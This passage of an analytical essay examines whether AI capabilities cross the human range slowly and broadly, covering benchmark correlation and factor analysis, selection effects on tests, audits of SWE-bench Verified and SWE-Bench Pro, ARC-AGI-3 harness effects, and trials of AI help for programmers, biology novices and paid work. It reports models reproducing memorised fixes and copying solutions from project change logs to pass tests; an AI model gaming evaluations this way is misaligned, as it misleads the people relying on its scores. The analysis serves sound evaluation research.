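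The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks by how much they demand of each of 18 abilities, gives a more basic reason for the disagreement. Factor analysis finds only the ways in which test-takers differ, so it does not detect a skill that every model in the sample has or that every model lacks, and the set of models changes every few months. The team considers it inconsistent to say both that models have one to three abilities and that their abilities are jagged, very good in some places and poor in others.

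The two claims are compatible if every model is jagged in the same way. Correlations don't depend on averages, so subtracting 40 points from every model's puzzle score would leave every correlation unchanged. Recall and puzzle-solving could correlate perfectly across models even if puzzle-solving lagged years behind recall in every one of them. A strong general factor therefore doesn't guarantee that skills will enter the human range together.

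### Two unrelated skills that correlate almost perfectly

Language models also differ from Spearman's test-takers in that newer models are generally better than older ones, while the people in a psychologist's sample usually have no such order. This makes correlations across models hard to interpret, because any two things that improved over the same years will correlate, even if neither influences the other.

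Suppose four companies each release one model a year, with separate teams working on chess and translation. The teams share nothing, but both skills improve by 15 points a year. Each year, company A is 3 points above average on both skills, B is above average only on chess, C only on translation, and D is 3 points below average on both. The table gives each model's chess score and then its translation score.

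| Year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23, 23 | 23, 17 | 17, 23 | 17, 17 |
| 2 | 38, 38 | 38, 32 | 32, 38 | 32, 32 |
| 3 | 53, 53 | 53, 47 | 47, 53 | 47, 47 |
| 4 | 68, 68 | 68, 62 | 62, 68 | 62, 62 |
| 5 | 83, 83 | 83, 77 | 77, 83 | 77, 77 |

Within any row, a model that is good at chess is no more likely than the others to be good at translation, so the correlation between the two skills is exactly 0. Across all twenty models, the yearly rise contributes 450 to the variance of each skill and the differences between companies contribute 9. Only the yearly rise is shared by both skills, so the correlation is 450/459, or 0.98. The first principal component would account for 99% of the variation, and an analyst who knew nothing about the teams might infer a general factor.

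The correlation also depends on how many years the sample covers. With only two adjacent years, the yearly rise contributes 56.25 instead of 450, and the correlation falls to 0.86. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. Its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank two models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

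### Comparing models of the same date

A better test compares models released at about the same time, or removes the effect of date from the scores and looks at what remains. Kearns did something similar with model size, because larger models also tend to be better at everything.

| Study | Models and tests | Effect removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | release date | first component's share | 90% | 77% |
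| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 tests | release date | first factor's share of the variation the tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 open models, 19 tasks | model size | average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Removing the date would leave a correlation of 0 in the chess and translation example, but much of the correlation remains in real data. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then measured how far each model scored above or below the line. Date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. All ten correlations between the remaining differences were still positive, with an average of 0.71. A model that did better than expected for its date in mathematics usually did so in programming too.

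Krakauer also analysed short periods separately. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. With so few models, chance alone produces a large first component, but according to his comparison with shuffled data, it would rarely account for more than about 58%. The general factor therefore also appears among models released around the same time.

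He attributes the fall from 92% to 77%, the "fall of G" in his title, to developers specialising, which is less convincing. He argues that time can't explain the fall because models within a period come only months apart, but the earlier period lasts a year, and he estimates that scores on one of the mathematics tests rose by 34 points a year. Some of the 92% could therefore arise simply because later models score higher. He had the necessary scores for only four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which is too few to test anything.

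Zhu's sample is larger and more recent, taken from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of July 2026, for which a single operator ran every test in the same way. Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share by 14.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. Many of the 96 entries repeat a model at a different reasoning setting, and when Zhu counted each model once, the fall was 24.1 points. How much of the general factor is due to date therefore remains uncertain, though parallel analysis still kept exactly one factor after the adjustment.

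Models of the same date can still differ in size and in how much their developers spent. Zhu could check this for 58 models with known training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Adjusting for both date and compute lowered the first factor's share by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points for date alone. These shares are too noisy to support strong conclusions on their own, but neither date nor compute seems to fully account for the general factor.

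### Epoch AI's deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce such scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Real models could lie somewhere in between.

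Differences in developers' budgets could explain why skills are correlated among models of the same date, even outside the deep world. If one developer has three times the money of another and spreads it over every skill, its models will be ahead on all of them without any single ability behind the scores. The correlation therefore counts against the simplest contingent world, where a model ahead in mathematics would have no reason to be ahead in programming, but not against one where budgets differ. Controlling for date doesn't remove the difference in budgets, and published compute figures capture only part of it because they leave out spending on specialised training data and experts.

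The history of AI supports both readings. AlphaGo could beat any human at Go but do nothing else, as in the contingent world. Language models trained simply to predict the next word of web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks, as in the deep world. The ARC puzzles complicate the second example, because whatever general ability the models gained from pretraining transferred poorly to the puzzles' coloured grids.

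Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer use and its models did not become equally exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised practice material for particular industries, which would be wasteful if one kind of training improved everything. But developers might pay for that material even if its benefits also transferred widely, so this evidence is not decisive either.

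Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on his five tests and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but most of this result comes from the arithmetic of removing the component. When all the tests have nearly equal weights in that component, removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then add up to roughly zero, so a high score on one test must come with low scores on others. For five tests with equal spreads, this forces an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though it may still mean something that certain tests, such as competition mathematics and GPQA, stay positively correlated.

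Zhu's results for work-like tests somewhat favour the deep reading. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures, and they did not form a factor of their own. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four from the other eleven tests. Release date and scale alone accounted for about 46% of the variation, while a simple average of the other tests accounted for 77%. Describing each model by three factors instead of one average raised this only to 81%, and the gain disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. The other eleven tests included the remaining work-like ones, which made prediction somewhat easier.

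Epoch AI proposes a more direct test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and absent from every model's training data, and see whether scores on it follow the general dimension. They would in the deep world but not in the contingent world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

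An experiment would avoid both difficulties. A developer could make copies of one model, train each copy further on a single skill, and measure all the other skills before and after. If a month of training in programming improved legal reasoning and chemistry about as much as training in those subjects did, that would be good evidence for the deep world. Small or patchy gains in the other skills would favour the contingent one. Comparing finished models from different companies can't settle the question, because the companies differ in too many ways.

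### What breadth adds to the reply

In either world, improvement on many correlated tests is weaker evidence than improvement on the same number of independent tests. The average of *K* tests that correlate at *r* is about as informative as *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) independent tests. Epoch AI's 15 benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.73. If every pair correlated at that level, the 15 would be about as informative as 1.3 independent tests. Fifteen benchmarks that rose together over several years therefore provide little more than one observation of slow progress.

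In a deep world, where a single ability drives the scores, people have watched a general ability improve over several years without suddenly passing everyone. That is close to the observation the reply needs, because it is hard to reconcile with a crossing in weeks. But a deep world also helps defenders of fast crossing. If anything made the underlying ability grow much faster, every skill would speed up at once, and no area would move slowly enough to give people time to adjust.

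If progress is broad only because developers spend money on many different skills, a defender of fast crossing can say that no general thinker has yet entered the human range. On this view, language models are a growing collection of separately trained skills, so their slow progress is weak evidence about how a general thinker would behave. This reply would defend the fast-crossing argument against the evidence from language models, but it would leave open whether the kind of machine the argument describes will ever exist.

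The contingent world is in one way more reassuring for people who want time to prepare. Epoch AI expects that in such a world every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for", and that broad progress would last only as long as growth and investment let developers keep paying. Skills that nobody pays for would lag, and the size of the lag would depend on how quickly people, or AI systems working for them, could produce training material for those skills.

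## How the choice of tests shapes the trend

Every trend so far depends on which tests people wrote, which results they reported and what developers trained their models to do. Benchmark selection is the effect of these decisions on a measured trend. In principle, it could make models look about as capable as humans for years no matter how fast they improved, and make progress look broader than it is.

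### How selection works

Test makers such as METR usually aim just beyond what current models can do, because a test on which every model scores 0% or 100% can't rank them. Once models get close to the top score on a test, people replace it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit with a public dashboard of model scores, switched to the harder SWE-Bench Pro when the best models neared the top score on SWE-bench Verified (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Tests on which models score 0% also tend to be left out of reports, because a developer launching a model gains little by including them, although a few test makers publicise such results.

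Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a program can score because they cost less to grade. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer in a moment, whereas an expert has to assess a legal strategy. Reinforcement learning also benefits from automatic scoring. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers can use reasoning models to automate any field where the base model knows enough and exact feedback on correctness is available. Benchmarks therefore cluster in the fields where training works best.

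Developers can also train towards a known test without seeing its hidden questions. They can have a model write new puzzles in the same format, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked, until it has practised on millions of puzzles. A hidden puzzle meant to be new will then resemble one the model has already practised on. The designers of the ARC puzzles believe this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This matches ARC's colour code, but the prompt neither mentioned ARC nor explained the code. That is good evidence that the training data contained many such puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to the model's score of about 85%.

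In the simplest case, the training data contains the test's questions and answers, so a model can reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination.

### A rule that keeps scores in the middle

Suppose a magazine reports on AI every month and includes only tests on which the best model scores between 5% and 80%. Suppose also that test makers supply tests evenly at every level of difficulty, and that scores follow the logistic curve of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the 3-point scale used earlier. The best model scores 5% on a test when it is 3 × ln 19 = 8.8 points below the test's difficulty, and 80% when it is 3 × ln 4 = 4.2 points above it. Each test therefore stays in the magazine while the best model gains 13 points.

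The average score in the magazine is the area under the curve between those two points, divided by the 13 points. The 3s cancel, leaving

average = (ln 5 − ln(20/19)) / (ln 19 + ln 4) = 0.36.

Neither the model's ability nor its rate of improvement appears in this formula, so the average is 36% in every issue.

| Gain per year | Average score in every issue | How long each test stays |
|---|---|---|
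| 5 points | 36% | 2.6 years |
| 15 points | 36% | about 10 months |
| 150 points | 36% | about 1 month |

If the magazine printed human scores beside the models' scores, the models could appear to be at human level indefinitely, because the editors could keep finding stronger people as the tests got harder. Test makers did this when they went from crowd workers on MMLU to PhD experts on GPQA. So the fact that the best models usually score somewhere in the middle of current tests is no evidence that they improve slowly. Readers could still judge how fast the models improve by how soon the magazine drops each test.

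Choosing among tests can't explain gains on a test that never changed. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the best score on it rose from about 34% in early 2024 to 97.5% in July 2026, when ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported results for that Anthropic model. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to Opus 5's 90.4%. Test makers decided when these gains began and which skill they covered, but choosing other tests later could not raise scores on the old ones. Apart from real improvement, the main things that could raise those scores are contamination and training towards the test.

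### Two audits of programming tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and passes only if its fix satisfies hidden checks. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having experts filter an older benchmark. In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown.

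The audit appeared in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It covers 138 problems that the reasoning model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the checks demanded details that a correct solution doesn't need. One problem's checks looked for a function called get_annotation, a name that the description never mentioned.
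- In 18.8%, the checks covered features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug, while its checks covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 of the 138 audited problems, or 16.4% of all 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%, only three points above the record. We can therefore infer little about the models from the slowdown, because they had almost reached the highest score they could get honestly.

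OpenAI also found contamination. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The checks for one of them required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

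On a 500-problem test, 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had gained in six months. That doesn't show that contamination caused the gain, since older models may have solved some of the same problems and the record may not have been GPT-5.2's. OpenAI competes on this leaderboard, which is a reason to treat its evidence with caution, although that evidence also counts against its own model.

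OpenAI stopped reporting the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a stricter standard than broken.

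Some of the faults raise scores, because incomplete checks let incomplete fixes pass. The agents flagged this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. If we leave those tasks out of the faulty total, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark is unfair to a model that does the work properly, so a model that solved everything else would score 75% to 77%. The record is 80.3%, which means the best model passed some unfair tasks by guessing the hidden requirements or by knowing the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' logs of past changes.

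Still, broken tasks can't account for the whole rise. Even if the best model passed all 34.1% of the tasks that the engineers called broken, and the earlier score of 23.3% came entirely from sound tasks, passes on sound tasks would have about doubled in eight months, from 23.3% of the benchmark to 46.2%. Only copying on sound tasks could make the real gain smaller than this. OpenAI's check in February had found much less contamination on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but it could not detect a model that looks up the answer while it works.

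### Games that people find easy

Most tests in this debate are hard for people, such as exams in medicine or doctoral science. The ARC Prize Foundation instead aims for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* puts it. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games, 110 of them hidden. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

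Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two completed it. As with ARC-AGI-2, its claim that humans solve 100% of the games does not mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The hidden games are harder for both people and models, so the average human score on those is probably lower.

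A model's score on a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among the testers who finished the level, and *a* is the number of actions the model takes. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 gets 1%. The credit for beating the baseline is limited. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total. The best score at release, 0.50%, was therefore equivalent to matching people on the easy opening level of about one game in thirteen and finishing nothing else.

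The next scores on the hidden games come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation's posts about Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the last two scores.

| Model | When | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | 0.43% | |
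| Claude Opus 4.8 | about June | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It sends the model each picture of the grid, passes back the model's move and determines how much the model can remember. The standard harness is the same simple set-up for models from every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the provider's harness, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and a summary replaces the oldest part of a long conversation.

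The test set-up makes a large difference even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official set-up, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When the set-up kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the provider's harness even at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 35.2% with the standard harness.

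ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with its own notes, and that companies can be compared fairly only under identical conditions. The second point is convincing, but for comparing models with people, the provider's harness seems closer to what the human testers experienced, since a person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago. Nobody should compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* shows that a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had itself repeated, used scores from different harnesses.

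### Whether ARC-AGI-3 was a fast crossing

On the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months, and the rise from 1.5% took only about three. Astra's score is probably above the average tester's. With the provider's harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation compares Astra with the median successful player, not the best, so the top of the human range is uncertain. Progress on this skill still looks like a fast crossing, and the foundation calls it a "step-function change".

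The ARC-AGI-3 score also rose faster than the steady index would suggest. At 15 points a year, the index gains 7.5 points in six months, but going from 0.50% to 62.7% on a logistic curve with a scale of 3 takes about 17. The scoring rule explains some of the difference. A model that halves its actions on a level quadruples its score until it approaches the limit, so ARC-AGI-3 separates models more sharply than an ordinary test does. The comparison is also rough, because the logistic curve describes pass rates and this score is not a pass rate.

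The starting point looks lower than it should for two reasons. The foundation later reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, but to save money it did not re-test the six models it had already scored, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a copy of its posts. Models in March also had some ability that the standard set-up did not bring out. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way, so the harness did not give it a general skill.

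Training for the test might also make the crossing look faster. Twenty-five games have been public since March, and the foundation's account of ARC-AGI-2 shows how a developer could generate many more. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which should limit the benefit of such training without removing it. The foundation also points out that every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Astra also still costs more than people. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a tester cost roughly $13 to $18.

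Most of the delay came before the skill reached the human range, which fits the earlier explanation of why the whole passage takes years but does not make the crossing of that range slow.

### What remains of the slow and broad pattern

Each kind of selection distorts the time that models seem to spend in the human range, but not always in the same direction.

| Effect | Apparent time in the human range |
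|---|---|
| Reporting only tests with middling scores | has no fixed length, and can look endless |
| Writing new tests where models still fail | longer for the whole set of tests |
| Checks that reject correct answers | longer, because scores level off early |
| Contamination and training towards a test | shorter |
| Preferring tasks that a program can score | probably shorter, because models learn these faster |

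Middling scores on the tests of the day therefore cannot be used as evidence for slow progress, and neither can the flattening on SWE-bench Verified. Crossing times on unchanged tests are still usable evidence. The crossing time for MMLU, up to four years, is the most useful because its makers wrote the test long before any model could pass it. Later choices of tests could not affect that interval, and any leaked questions would have shortened it.

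Adding ARC-AGI-3 extends the passage to six years, from September 2020 to September 2026. A defender of fast crossing can object that the last two years count only because a foundation looked for tasks that models couldn't do. The objection has some force, but working out an unfamiliar game without instructions is a basic part of what people mean by general thinking. An estimate of four to six years seems reasonable, and the lower figure depends much less on test makers' choices.

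Each ARC set lasted less time than the one before, which is a reason not to call that passage steady. Models took about five years to reach the nominal human score on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year to pass the average person on ARC-AGI-2, and under six months on ARC-AGI-3. In the magazine example, a shorter stay means faster progress. Three tests are too few to measure an acceleration, especially since the prize money and publicity gave developers more reason to work on each new set, but the sequence doesn't support the idea that crossings are getting slower.

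The evidence for broad progress depends more on the choice of tests. Models improved together on mathematics, programming, science questions and puzzles, all of which a program can score. There are exceptions, such as GDPval, a benchmark of professional work in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, but OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive. If developers have to work on each skill separately, as the contingent reading holds, tests that are easy to score would overstate how far progress extends. So the benchmarks support broad progress across tasks with checkable answers, which is a narrower claim than progress in thinking generally.

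According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a way to follow progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Developers can apply it to the same text year after year instead of making new tests. But base models have had only pretraining, so the series would miss much of the improvement since 2024 and would lack a human baseline.

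## Controlled trials and results from real work

Benchmarks don't show whether gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to paid work. Researchers have studied this in two main ways. Some give people an AI model and measure how much better or faster they work. Others give a model a paid task and compare the result with a professional's.

Comparing a model's work with a professional's shows directly where the model falls in the human range, but measuring how much it helps someone does not. A spelling checker speeds up writers, though it is far less capable than they are. A model as good as an average employee can slow down an excellent one, who has to explain the job to it and then check the result.

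### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known trial of AI assistance is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers listed their tasks first, they could not look more productive by splitting one task into three or by writing longer code.

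The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor called Cursor. Tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

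Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. Many of the five are specific to this setting, so the researchers warn against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere.

The slowdown can be reconciled with METR's chart of time horizons. METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon by how long tasks take newcomers to the code, and an hour for a newcomer corresponds to only 3 to 12 minutes for a maintainer. The two-hour tasks in the trial were therefore at least ten times longer than the tasks the model could complete with a 50% success rate.

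METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which carry out many-step tasks on their own. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither group clearly benefited.

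METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective.

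Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. In total, AI cuts 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If she keeps the two 90% tasks out of a controlled trial, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. The missing tasks are the ones where models have improved most, so this kind of trial becomes less informative as models get better.

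Surveys avoid the problem of missing tasks but rely on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In a May survey, METR (2026) found a median self-reported speed-up of three times, and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of people's work. Respondents estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025, during the period when METR measured a slowdown among the 16 programmers it studied. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that result.

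The trials suggest that AI probably slowed down experts working on code they knew well in early 2025, and probably no longer did by the end of the year. They don't show how close a model is to matching those experts, because every result comes from a person who could take over whenever the model failed.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By 2025, models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, including tests on planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave them eight weeks of four-hour sessions. The tasks represented the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence,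 and participants had to choose their own methods and materials.

The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The models were the best available in mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added in August. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Of the people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of those without. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues had chosen the size of the trial expecting about 19% to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant about 12% succeeding instead of 6.6%. So the trial could easily have missed a large benefit on the whole sequence.

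The results for individual tasks are more informative. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

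Their records suggest why the models' better test scores did not translate into more help. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and wrong materials for one of the core tasks, errors a beginner is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them. Over the weeks, people without AI grew more confident that it would have helped them, while those with it grew less confident that it had.

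Hong and colleagues measured how much a model helps beginners rather than how much it knows. An expert might have spotted the wrong sequences and got much more from the same answers. The trial is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are at least four generations newer. But in mid-2025 a model could score above the human range on a written test and still make little measurable difference to whether a beginner completed the job.

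### Paid work done by models alone

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, tests models without a human user. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a finished piece for each, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

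For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with the professional's without being told which was which. They spent more than an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of cases. By December 2025 the rate had reached 70.9%, a figure that Arora (2025) examines in *GDPVAL*. On this measure, models went from slightly behind the professionals to clearly ahead in a few months.

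More recent scores can't extend this series because they don't measure how often a model would beat a professional. GDPval-AA v2 rates models against one another, as chess players are rated. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on this version, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On a normal chess scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

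*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on a different kind of work and finds a very different result. It collects 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They include architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and sound editing. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

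Each system received the client's brief and files. Three people then judged, by majority vote, whether its work was at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best of the six systems, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. The judges rejected work that was poor, unfinished or unusable, such as an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

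The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores for the next eight months. The counts below are the rates multiplied by 240.

| System | Projects as good as the freelancer's | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

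The Decoder reported a slightly higher rate for Fable 5, 16.1%. Chance could move a score of 15.8% on 240 projects by four or five points either way, so Fable 5's lead is solid, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 may not be. Some of the rise came from better conditions. The three newest models had up to 24 hours per project, a full desktop computer with professional software, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out.

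Scores on the freelance projects rose quickly in relative terms but more slowly than on an ordinary exam. GPT-5, at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, scored 1.7%, and Fable 5, at 162.5, scored 15.8%. Fitting the index's logistic curve to these scores gives a scale of about 5 points, compared with the 3 points assumed earlier for a single test. With a scale of 5, climbing from 10% to 90% takes about 22 index points, or a year and a half at the recent pace, instead of ten and a half months. Two models are too few to rely on, and the improved conditions make the curve look steeper than it is, so the real climb would probably take longer. Freelance projects seem to vary more in difficulty than exam questions, which would explain the slower climb.

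In autumn 2025 the best models were almost level with professionals on GDPval but scored close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. The kind of work matters more than its length in explaining this gap. GDPval consists mostly of documents, while much of the Remote Labor Index requires a model to see, hear or operate graphical software. Models did well on the index's reports, logos and simple data graphics, which resemble what they already handle on other tests. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken the freelancer longer, so a time horizon also fits this work poorly.

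These two tests confirm that progress at work has been broad but uneven. They also correct a bias in automatically scored tests. When the center built an automated judge and tuned it on older models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 6.3% that people passed. Using its scores would have exaggerated the model's improvement. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that did not match it. Catching the mismatch requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which today's agents do badly.

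Neither test can show when a crossing began, because both compare models only with experienced professionals. The freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had worked an average of more than 2,300 hours each through the website Upwork. Untrained people might also complete almost none of the same 240 projects, many of which need 3D or video software. A model that completes 2.5% of them could then already be ahead of a typical adult. Paying a few dozen untrained people to try the projects would show whether this is so, and would cost far less than building a new benchmark.

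### Output in everyday programming

Field studies count what programmers produce in their everyday work instead of timing tasks listed in advance. The field studies that Becker and colleagues review found that AI raised output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review. These counts can rise without anyone getting more done, so Becker and colleagues listed their own tasks in advance.

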